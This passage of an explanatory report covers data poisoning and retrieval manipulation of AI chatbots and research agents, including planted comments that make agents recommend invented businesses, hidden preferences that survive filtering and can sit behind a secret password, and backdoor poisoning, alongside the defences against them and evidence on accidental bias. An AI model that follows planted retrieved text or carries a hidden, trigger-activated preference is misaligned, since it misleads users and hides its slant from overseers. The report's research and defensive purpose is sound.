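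NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, tested on ten false claims, repeated them more than 28 per cent of the time. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May, but the public summary, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no rate. These audits cover false claims in the news generally, so they measure how often chatbots repeat such claims, not how successful any poisoning campaign has been.

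NPR collected its data in July 2026 and found that chatbots debunked about three quarters of the claims. Unlike most audits, it also compared chatbots with ordinary search results. NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left claims wholly unchallenged less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims they covered. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its failed answers, which suggests that poor sources contributed to its mistakes.

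#### Citing sanctioned outlets

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) measured how often chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources, rather than how often they gave false answers. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited such sources, according to Mediaconnect's *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media* (2025). The Insider reports a rate of 28.5 per cent for questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, but 10 per cent or less for war crimes and refugees. Research covered by Euronews (2026) found that the language of the question can also matter.

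ISD's figure is higher than the 8 per cent for Pravda links partly because it covers many more outlets. It also includes legitimate uses, since an answer about Russia's position may need to quote a Russian official. More worryingly, chatbots often failed to recognise sanctioned material that reached them through an intermediary. In three languages, ChatGPT cited an article by the state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted.

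In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of how chatbots handle one sanctioned source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice (Euronews, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). The Foundation is an influence operation with links to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. Miller, who led the research, writes in *AI Manipulation* (2026) that 16.6 per cent of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's aim. Another 30.9 per cent discussed its claims without saying that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. The two figures should not be added together, because failing to disclose a source's status is a different fault from endorsing its claims.

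Miller attributes the results to retrieval, which he distinguishes from an attack on training data. The answers contained 437 different links to the operation's material, so the models had retrieved at least some of it from the web. But flyingpenguin objects that the researchers never checked whether the models were also reproducing material from their training data.

The evidence that the operation designed its sites for AI is weaker. Miller points out that 98 per cent of the pages examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. According to flyingpenguin, a standard WordPress plugin automatically adds the setting that allows this, and the Euronews article about the research has the same setting.

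### Comments that influence AI search

Besides exploiting data voids, an attacker can add a comment to a page that chatbots already consult on a busy subject. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many web searches on one question and write a report with sources. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 subjects to three open systems and found that differently worded questions often led to the same few pages on Reddit, YouTube or Facebook.

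They then simulated an attack. Whenever a search returned one chosen page, their software added about 13 words to the short extract that the agent received. In one case the words recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, as the best Mexican food near Austin. The agent Co-STORM described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

When the altered extract reached an agent, the finished report mentioned the invented product or business 38 to 51 per cent of the time, depending on the system. Because search results vary, the extract did not always reach the agent. It reached Co-STORM in 60.6 per cent of runs and led to a mention in about half of those, an overall success rate of 30.7 per cent.

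The success rate also depended on the subject. Once an agent had received the text, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in at least two thirds of the reports on that subject, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30 per cent. These results don't show that a comment could make an agent deny a well-documented fact, because adding a name to a list of restaurants doesn't contradict anything else the agent has read.

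The headline of 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* is stronger than the experiment supports. For ethical reasons, the researchers simulated comments instead of changing live pages, so the comments were never subject to moderation. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026. Commercial systems differ in how much they rely on user-written pages. For the same questions, such pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, compared with 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research.

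After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of several online communities told the researchers that people were posting material to manipulate AI answers. One of the communities discusses medical supplements, so Zhang and colleagues ran another simulation with 460 questions about them. Altering one page made the agent recommend a non-existent compound 10 per cent of the time.

Someone trying to slant even a small language model through web comments would need thousands of them to survive curation of the pretraining data. With retrieval, one comment on the right page may be enough, although its influence ends when a moderator deletes it or the search engine stops returning the page.

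### How often ordinary users meet planted claims

Audits measure how chatbots answer questions about false claims, but not how often people ask such questions. If one question in 10,000 concerned a false claim and chatbots repeated the claim a third of the time, one answer in 30,000 would repeat a false claim. A Google spokesperson told NPR that its questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but it and other AI companies hold data that could show how common such questions are. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish this data in aggregated form.

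Broader questions seem to carry less risk. When a researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asked ChatGPT and Copilot about Russia's motives in Ukraine, both gave mainstream explanations.

Web traffic provides a rough check. Espreso reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last quarter of 2025, a small fraction of the traffic to the major Russian outlets. The figure excludes people who read an answer without clicking a link, and it includes people who wanted to read RT and asked a chatbot to find it.

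Some users can face a serious problem even when the average is low. Many people ask about the same event just after an attack or during an election, when reliable reports are scarce. A campaign can also tell its audience to look up a phrase that only its own pages use, so that the answer comes from those pages.

### What audits leave open about training

The audits suggest that training may make chatbots' answers either more or less accurate. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once the articles are in its training data. If models can learn the rebuttal of a story in training, they can presumably learn the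 story too, but this doesn't show that any chatbot has learned one from the Pravda network.

An auditor could test this by repeating the questions to the same model with web search off and adding questions about unpublished falsehoods invented for the test. If the model affirms the invented claims as often as the Pravda claims, it is only agreeing with the question. If it affirms the Pravda claims more often, it probably learned something about them in training, though perhaps from other outlets that published the same stories.

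Even that test would cover only specific false claims. Yes-or-no questions, like the paired sentences in the brand experiments, would not show whether a chatbot tends to mention one side's losses and omit the other's.

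## Trials of defences

Developers can use most defences without knowing who planted a text or why. For example, they can block a website, reduce the influence of any small group of examples, or correct a skewed answer.

### Removing sources and topics

*TildeOpen LLM* describes how developers at the Latvian company Tilde tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They first blocked websites in any language. Their blocklists covered outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and other sources of disinformation taken from public lists and their own.

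The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they added a Russian-only filter. A program sorted the documents into 200 groups by the words they tended to share. The developers then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

Several parties decided what counted as propaganda. The EU and the Latvian regulator chose the sanctioned and restricted sites, and the developers describe compliance as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. The developers chose the topic filter themselves. A developer in Moscow could use the same technique to delete criticism of the war.

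Sorting by topic also doesn't separate opposing views on the same topic. An exiled Russian journalist who writes about the war uses many of the same words as a state broadcaster, so the program would probably put both in the same group. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They accepted this because Russian law suppresses opposing views and punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison.

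The effect of the filters is unknown. The developers did not test the model for political bias, and they say it may still repeat Russian propaganda. Training took about 1.5 million GPU hours, which made comparison runs too expensive. A smaller comparison would be affordable, since Graf and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four server nodes. Training two models of that size, one with the filters and one without, could show whether the deletions change answers about the war.

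Part of the developers' case for filtering is weak because it relies on the misread figure of 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024 and on NewsGuard's first audit of the network, whose results probably reflected retrieval more than training. Their point about Russian law is stronger because it doesn't depend on the network having influenced any model.

The developers knew of no earlier language model with such a filter. Lapa LLM, a Ukrainian project, also discloses its methods for detecting disinformation and propaganda in training data.

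A developer could instead judge each page by its content. *SWARM*, which found that a blocklist missed most pages supporting Russian narratives, also tested classifiers on them. The best language model achieved an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the share of propaganda pages that a classifier finds with the share of pages it flags that are propaganda, so a classifier with 73 per cent on both would score 0.73. Conventional classifiers reached only about 0.5. Smaller language models tended to mistake pages on the same subject for pages that endorsed the narrative, so a developer who relied on one might delete fact-checks along with the propaganda.

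### Curation that treats comments separately

Because curation filters usually score whole pages, a short planted comment rarely affects whether a page passes. In one of Graf and colleagues' simulations, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia still scored nearly 300 times the quality filter's minimum for its topic.

Graf and colleagues propose three changes but tested none of them. One is to delete comments or filter them separately from the article. This looks technically feasible because one system, WordPress, runs 85 per cent of the pages with comments. But deleting all comments would also remove useful corrections and answers to technical questions, and a separate quality filter might still let through fluent praise for a brand of car.

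The second proposal concerns provenance, meaning where a text came from. A developer could flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight in training. This would also reduce the influence of the article on such a page, which the attacker did not write. A determined attacker could also register accounts elsewhere.

The remaining proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as higher risk. Genuine discussions also grow between crawls, so this check would flag many harmless pages. It would also miss a malicious comment that was already there when the crawler first copied the page.

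Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. These measures would protect every developer that uses their pages, but the owners would have to pay for them.

Rewriting pages with a language model preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about brands, but it may still weaken their effect. Graf and colleagues had planted the claims as labelled questions and answers, and only about half of the surviving claims kept that format. In their training experiments, claims without labels left no measurable slant in the largest model after post-training. However, they did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so the benefit is speculative.

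Quality filters do better against unnatural text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested a method that lets dataset owners detect whether a model was trained on their data. The method uses artificial passages that the researchers did not try to disguise, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. That result doesn't apply to slant poisoning, which can use ordinary sentences.

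### Searching fine-tuning data for poison

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to examine every example, but automatic screening has performed badly in recent tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. Most set-ups found no poisoned examples. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model leak private data rather than slant its answers, but they resembled ordinary training examples on the same subject, and slanted examples might too.

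Some researchers have suggested removing the examples on which a model's loss stays high, on the theory that a model learns genuine examples faster than poisoned ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this defence against an attack that biases a model by teaching it to refuse certain requests. About 100 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48 per cent of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half at random would. Refusals are easier to learn than full answers, so the poisoned examples did not keep a high loss.

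*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test. The researchers had one language model write short answers to everyday requests while favouring a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject and trained other models on the rest. When asked to name their favourites, most of these models chose the planted subject far more often than models trained on clean data did.

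The preference survived all 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data, although one, a control, only deleted a random tenth of the examples. In another, the researchers gave a language model a full description of the attack and the favoured subject, and asked it to remove suspicious examples. In a third, a language model paraphrased every answer. The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison, but it chose the correct category out of five only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Two of the simpler defences stopped more conventional poisoning attacks.

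The attacker in the main experiments was unusually powerful, because all of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A company that sells machine-written training data could have that much control, but someone who posts comments on the web could not. In a further test with Reagan as the subject, the attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time on one model and 6 per cent on another.

Mixing in trusted data should help against this attack, because its success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found the opposite for backdoors. The difference fits the earlier evidence that genuine text can dilute slant more easily than it can dilute a made-up trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers check where data came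 from, check whole datasets, and test the finished model.

### Outlier removal and its limits

Researchers can sometimes prove how much damage an attacker could do to a model that sorts cases into categories. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied a defence that discards outliers and then trains on the remaining data. The filter averages the records in each category, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", and removes any record too far from the average for its labelled category.

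The attacker can still plant records that get past the filter. To limit their effect, Steinhardt and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, which can be any fixed setting of the parameters. Let *L* be the reference model's average loss on the genuine records, *W* the largest loss it would have on any record that the filter accepts, and *r* the number of planted records for each genuine one. The trained model's average loss on the genuine records is then at most

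*L* + *r* × *W*

Training chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss cannot exceed the reference model's on the same data. The genuine records contribute *L* to the reference model's total and the planted ones at most *r* × *W*, so neither model's total can exceed *L* + *r* × *W*. The trained model's loss on the genuine records is part of its total, so it cannot exceed this limit either. The defender can search for the reference model that gives the lowest limit.

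If *L* is 0.1, *r* is 0.03 and *W* is 2, the loss cannot exceed 0.16. If the filter lets through records with a loss of 20, the limit rises to 0.7. A filter therefore helps only if some accurate model also has a low loss on everything the filter accepts. The proof also assumes that there is enough data for the loss on new cases to be similar to the loss in training, and that discarding genuine outliers hardly changes the model.

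Steinhardt and colleagues tested an idealised filter that used the true averages, unaffected by poison. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried pushed the error rate above 4 per cent, even with 30 planted images for every 100 genuine ones. The guaranteed upper limits on the error rate were 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for the animals. Film reviews were much harder to protect, and three planted reviews for every 100 genuine ones raised the error rate from 12 to 23 per cent. Reviews contain many words that have little to do with the verdict, which gives an attacker more ways to write a harmful review that the filter accepts.

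A real developer has to calculate the averages from data that may contain poison. With up to 5 planted images per 100, Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee good results on both image datasets. With 30 per 100, the attacker could shift the averages, and the error rate on the digits rose to 40 per cent. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later found that attackers could often get past such filters with a small share of poisoned data.

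The guarantee also covers only average performance, which makes it a poor defence against attacks on small groups. In the loan example, minority applicants made up 5 per cent of the records, so a model with a guaranteed error rate of at most 7 per cent could still be wrong about every one of them.

### Letting many models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits an attacker's influence without trying to identify poisoned examples. It splits the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each slice, and has the models vote on every new case. A formula assigns each example to a slice based only on that example's content, so adding one example cannot move the others to different slices.

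Suppose 1,000 models vote 601 to 399 to approve a loan, and someone then adds 100 poisoned examples to the training data. Each example enters only one model's slice of the data, so it can flip at most one vote. In the worst case the result is 501 to 499, and the loan is still approved. With 101 poisoned examples, the attacker could force a tie. Altering an existing example can affect two slices, because the old version is removed from one and the new version may be placed in another. The same vote is therefore guaranteed to withstand only 50 altered examples.

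More slices can produce a larger margin, but they leave each model with less data to learn from. The table shows this trade-off for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column gives the number of changes under which at least half of the test predictions are guaranteed to stay correct.

| Dataset and possible attack | Slices | Accuracy without attack | Guaranteed changes |
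|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, images added or removed | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, images added or removed | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or removed | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| CIFAR-10, only labels changed | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, only labels changed | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

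For the photographs, the defence greatly reduces accuracy and protects half of the predictions against only nine planted images. It works much better when the developer trusts the photographs and suspects only the labels, because all the models can then learn from the full set of photographs while each uses only its own share of the labels. This could happen when a firm collects its own images but pays outside workers to label them.

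According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting by the most data-efficient models already comes within a constant factor of the strongest possible protection, if the paper's conjecture is true.

Small groups fare badly here too. If the bank split its 10,000 loan records into 1,000 slices, each would contain about ten records, and roughly 600 would have no minority applicants. Voting also preserves accidental bias, because if most slices of the genuine records reflect the same old prejudice, most of the models will reproduce it.

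For a large language model, the slices would be too small. TildeOpen was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so each of 1,000 slices would hold 2 billion, less than Graf and colleagues used for their smallest model, which had only 65 million parameters. The developer would also have to run 1,000 models to produce each answer. Two models rarely write the same paragraph, so it is unclear what they would vote on.

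To guarantee that 250 planted documents could not change an answer, the winning answer would also need a lead of more than 500 votes. The smallest amount of text that slanted Graf and colleagues' largest model was equivalent to about 10,000 comments. If each comment were on a different page, the same guarantee would require a lead of more than 20,000 votes, and therefore more than 20,000 models.

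### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

A developer can also check a model's output without changing the model. The researchers who planted medical misinformation in a training set built a checker that compares the claims in a chatbot's answer with a knowledge graph, a database of fixed relationships such as which drug treats which disease.

In a simulation, the checker detected 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone. It worked in nearly real time and can run on consumer-grade hardware. It needs only the model's answers, so a hospital could use it with a commercial chatbot whose training data is secret. It could also catch errors that the chatbot generated without any poisoning.

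The 91.9 per cent figure is the checker's sensitivity, which doesn't account for false alarms. These matter because most answers are probably harmless. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful and the checker wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, it would catch about 92 harmful answers but also flag 990 harmless ones. Doctors might then start to ignore its warnings.

The checker is also only as reliable as its graph. Researchers often build such graphs from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigated whether an attacker could corrupt one with machine-written text. The graph may also lack a new treatment, so the checker could mark a correct answer about it as false.

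*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking a model's answers against medical databases as one of several safeguards, since poisoned models can still do well on standard benchmarks. The method suits medicine because many of the facts are settled and easy to express as relationships. No comparable database could show whether Citroen makes more comfortable cars than Renault, or whether an account of a war leaves out too much.

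### Testing by group, language and topic

Developers can test directly for skew by comparing a model's results across groups of people, languages and topics. These tests can find skew whether it came from an attacker, old hiring decisions or the developer's own choices.

In the loan example, 100 invented refusals lowered the minority's approval rate by about 8 percentage points and barely changed the overall rate. If a model reproduced this drop, a separate check of minority applicants could find it, but only with a large enough sample. With 100 minority applicants, chance could easily move the approval rate by nearly 10 points, more than the attack did. With 400, that margin would shrink to about 5 points, small enough for the drop to stand out.

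The developer also needs test data that the attacker could not alter, because a poisoned model may look accurate when tested on records containing the same invented refusals. Comparing approval rates between groups avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing who deserved a loan, but a difference may have a legitimate explanation.

Checking more groups produces more false alarms. If a bank tests 500 combinations of age, job and district, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 25 combinations will look unfair by chance. The bank could repeat the tests on new applicants and investigate only the differences that appear again.

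Language models need to be tested in each language. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four models that shared a base model but had been fine-tuned for different language communities, asking them in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed subjects, including Crimea and the killings at Bucha. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. This is the opposite of what a buyer would expect from the models' intended audiences.

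Tilde's developers did not run bias tests, partly because no suitable tests exist for many of their languages. They found no established bias benchmark that included Latvian or Lithuanian, and they argue that translating American questions about race would not measure prejudice in Latvia. But a short list of disputed claims, like the one in *Friend or Foe?*, would be much easier to write than a general benchmark and would directly test for what the propaganda filter was meant to prevent.

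Topics are the hardest to cover because a developer has to guess what an attacker cares about. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on their poisoned models, including direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and an automated system in which one language model interrogates another. The audits sometimes detected the attack even though filtering the data had failed. They did worse when the preference appeared only after a secret password.

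## Deliberate poisoning and accidental bias compared for businesses

Whether poisoning or accidental bias is the greater risk to a business depends mainly on where its models get their data. A bank that trains a model on its own loan records faces different potential attackers than a shop that rents a chatbot or a website that ranks products by customer reviews.

### How attackers could reach different firms

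Many firms buy a finished model or rent one over the internet. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Ten used a rented AI service, and only two built their systems from scratch. An attacker who wants to influence a supplier's customer through training has to get material past the supplier's curation, and the change then affects every other customer too. This suits a propagandist or advertiser who wants a large audience, but it is of little use to someone who wants to harm a single business.

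Attackers can reach these customers more easily through retrieval. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether AI systems that do research would use a poisoned dataset planted online. The three systems retrieved it in 84 per cent of runs, and in 50 per cent they reached the attacker's conclusion without any caveat. Much of their apparent resistance was luck, because they often missed the dataset only by choosing poor search terms. A planted dataset could similarly mislead a firm that asks an AI system to research a market.

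Fewer people can poison a model that a firm trains on its own records, mainly its employees, the contractors who label its data, and customers whose applications or transactions become records. A dishonest borrower gains little by poisoning a credit model and can more simply lie on one application. The benefit of poisoning arrives only after the next retraining and goes to everyone with a similar profile. A criminal group that plans thousands of card payments has a better reason to poison a fraud detector, so that it classifies the group's payment patterns as normal. A resentful employee may want the project to fail.

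Attackers can most easily reach models that keep learning from the public. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, describes poisoning as particularly relevant to models that are continuously updated with new data. The attacker may need only some user accounts, and can often see quickly whether the attack has worked. The attacker often profits, as when a spammer's mail gets through or a seller's product rises in the rankings. The attacks on Gmail's spam filter were of this type.

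Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence language models built from web data. A successful attempt could affect millions of users, but it may take a great deal of text, as the estimate of 250,000 comments for one pair of brands suggests. Few businesses build such models, and the risk matters to other firms mainly because they buy from the businesses that do.

A company can belong to several of these groups. A bank may train its own credit model, rent a chatbot for customer service and let its fraud detector learn from customers' reports.

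### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys give very different figures for both problems. Kumar and colleagues asked what organisations feared, while Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked practitioners what they had seen. More recent figures come from the compliance software company IO (2025) and the consultancy EY (2025). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly collection of data on AI, contains two more surveys, one each with the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture.

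| Survey | Who answered | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | The one attack that would affect them most | 10 chose poisoning |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 AI practitioners | Cases of someone getting round an AI system | 17.3% had seen any, 1.4% described poisoning |
| IO | 3,001 security managers | Security incidents in the past 12 months | 26% reported poisoning |
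| McKinsey | 759 business leaders | Harmful AI incidents in the past year | 8% had one |
| Accenture and Stanford | 1,500 firms with revenue of at least $500 million | Types of AI incident in the past two years | 56% adversarial attack, 47% model bias |
| EY | 975 executives at firms with revenue over $1 billion | Harm from AI risks | 53% reported biased outputs |

#### Fears and first-hand reports

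Interviewees in Kumar and colleagues' survey could choose one attack on AI from a list of 11 as their top fear, and they chose poisoning most often. The list left out failures that involve no attacker, so nobody could choose accidental bias. Most of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, including ten in cybersecurity. The published answers add up to 29 rather than 28, so the counts are slightly unreliable.

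Some interviewees considered ordinary hacking more urgent. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threat and said that attacks on AI looked "futuristic". Only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the fame of Microsoft's Tay may explain the interest in poisoning, and one financial technology firm cited Tay when explaining its concern about inappropriate recommendations.

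Grosse and colleagues' results are more informative because they asked people to describe what had happened. Of the 139 practitioners, 24 had seen someone get round an AI system, but only five described an attack on the AI itself. Two of the five described poisoning, one of them vaguely. In the other case, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they felt threatened by automation.

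Another practitioner had seen an accident that looked like poisoning. Because of a badly configured filter, one family of malware was so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one.

Practitioners who thought poisoning was irrelevant to their work most often said that outsiders could not access their data (14 replies). Nine said the attack did not fit how they used AI, and eight doubted that anyone would want to carry it out. These reasons are sensible, but the first overlooks insiders, such as the people who sabotaged the labelling, who had legitimate access. Only three of those who considered poisoning relevant mentioned that it could introduce bias, so most were apparently thinking of other kinds of damage.

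The survey is small, and Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and online communities, so the 1.4 per cent is not an estimate for businesses in general. But it suggests that researchers who don't ask respondents for details will count many events that were not poisoning.

#### The claim that a quarter of firms were poisoned

IO's 26 per cent would represent about 780 of its respondents. *The state of information security report 2025* found that 30 per cent reported phishing, 29 per cent malware and 19 per cent ransomware (Muncaster, 2025). Poisoning would then be nearly as common as phishing, which is hard to believe because a phishing attack needs only an email address, while poisoning needs a model that is still learning and access to its data.

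The wording of the question may explain part of the figure. IO's press release describes poisoning as hackers corrupting training data to plant backdoors, sabotage performance or manipulate outcomes. Managers were asked which types of incident their business had "experienced", so some may have counted a failed attempt, a suspicion, or a chatbot that gave a wrong answer after reading a bad web page.

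Another result casts doubt on the survey's answers in general. In the same survey, 71 per cent of respondents said their organisation had been fined over data protection in the past year. If that share held for the 2,000 UK respondents, about 1,400 of them worked for organisations that had been fined, far more than the number of organisations the UK's data protection regulator fines in a year.

People can also report concern about attacks that don't exist. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents about an invented attack, in which altered training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. IO has published no such check for its survey, and a high figure helps it sell its products. The figure is weak evidence that a quarter of firms have had their training data poisoned.

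#### Two incompatible figures in one report

The AI Index cites an Accenture survey in which 56 per cent of firms had experienced an adversarial attack, and a McKinsey survey in which only 8 per cent had any AI incident. Both figures can be right because the surveys measured different things. McKinsey used a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that requires actual harm to people, property, rights, critical infrastructure or the environment, so an attack that the firm blocked would not count. The Accenture survey also covered two years instead of one, and only large firms.

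The percentages may also have different bases. Stanford HAI does not say whether the 56 per cent refers to all 1,500 firms or only to those that had an incident. If it refers only to firms that had an incident, and if those are 8 per cent of all firms, attacks affected about 4.5 per cent of all firms and model bias about 3.8 per cent.

On either reading, attacks' lead over bias is weak evidence about poisoning. The term "adversarial attack" also covers inputs designed to fool a finished model, which are much easier to produce than poisoned training data, and the term "model bias" doesn't specify how the bias arose.

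The following edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), again puts the share of firms with an incident at 8 per cent. In the same survey, 72 per cent of respondents considered cybersecurity a relevant AI risk, and 61 per cent were working to reduce it. For fairness, the figures were 30 and 22 per cent. Businesses seem to worry more about attackers than about unfairness, but cybersecurity includes stolen data and other hacking as well as poisoning. Inaccuracy was the risk most often considered relevant, at 74 per cent. A firm that uses a chatbot only to summarise documents probably has more to fear from ordinary errors than from poisoning or bias.

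At the other extreme, 99 per cent of firms in EY's survey reported financial losses from AI-related risks. EY counts setbacks to sustainability goals and breaches of AI regulations among those risks, which helps explain the gap. It puts the average loss at $4.4 million but does not say how much came from biased outputs. Like IO, EY has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells advice on managing risk.

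### What incident records contain

Incident records avoid some of the problems of surveys because readers can check what happened. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorted a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause. The largest category was AI failure, with 89 incidents, but this includes errors and malfunctions as well as biased output.

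Most of the database's attacks on AI systems took place in experiments and did no real harm. In the harmful cases, users had often tricked a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. Hoffmann found that the relevant attacks targeted systems already in use. Some could still have involved poisoning, because a system can keep learning after its release, but the finding does not suggest that poisoned training sets are a common source of recorded harm.

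Hoffmann treats some doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent, so deniable bias of the kind Yeung described could be classified as accidental.

A larger, automated classification in the AI Incident Database labels 560 of 988 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. Much of the intentional harm has nothing to do with poisoning. The category for malicious actors contains 283 incidents, including 193 of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation and 84 of disinformation, surveillance and similar campaigns. A criminal who fakes an actor's voice to deceive fans, for example, is misusing a model that works as its developer intended.

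This classification has no separate category for poisoning, which would best fit under security vulnerabilities and attacks. That group is part of the privacy and security category, which has 76 incidents, or under 8 per cent of the total. Only 22 incidents arose before a system came into use, and these can include simple coding errors. By comparison, 115 incidents involve unfair discrimination or misrepresentation.

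The MIT AI Risk Repository, whose categories the database uses, warns that these patterns are only indicative. A language model assigns the labels, and the reports come from volunteers. Some harms also never reach the press. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision, and a firm that discovers poisoned data may choose not to disclose it.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds the same imbalance in AI security generally, with an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented incidents. It still recommends preparing for attacks because their impact could be high.

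### Documented cases of accidental bias

The best-known example comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of poor health. But hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

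The developer had chosen to predict cost when the hospitals needed to know about illness. Nobody had falsified a record or set out to exclude Black patients, so a search for planted data would have found nothing.

Bias can be costly in lending too. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI models for unfair effects. She also alleged that one model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. The settlement also covered other lending practices, so only part of the sum was for the bias claim.

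The most important hiring case so far is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his intentional discrimination claims but let his disparate impact claims proceed. The judge also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, even though it had not decided whom to hire.

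In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The case already matters to businesses because a supplier may have to defend its model in court even if nobody alleges an attack or proves intent.

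An employer can deliberately build bias into hiring software without poisoning its training data. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that it had programmed its hiring software to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

### Legal duties

Liability for disparate impact does not depend on intent, so evidence that an outsider planted the bias would not by itself excuse a US employer. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws.

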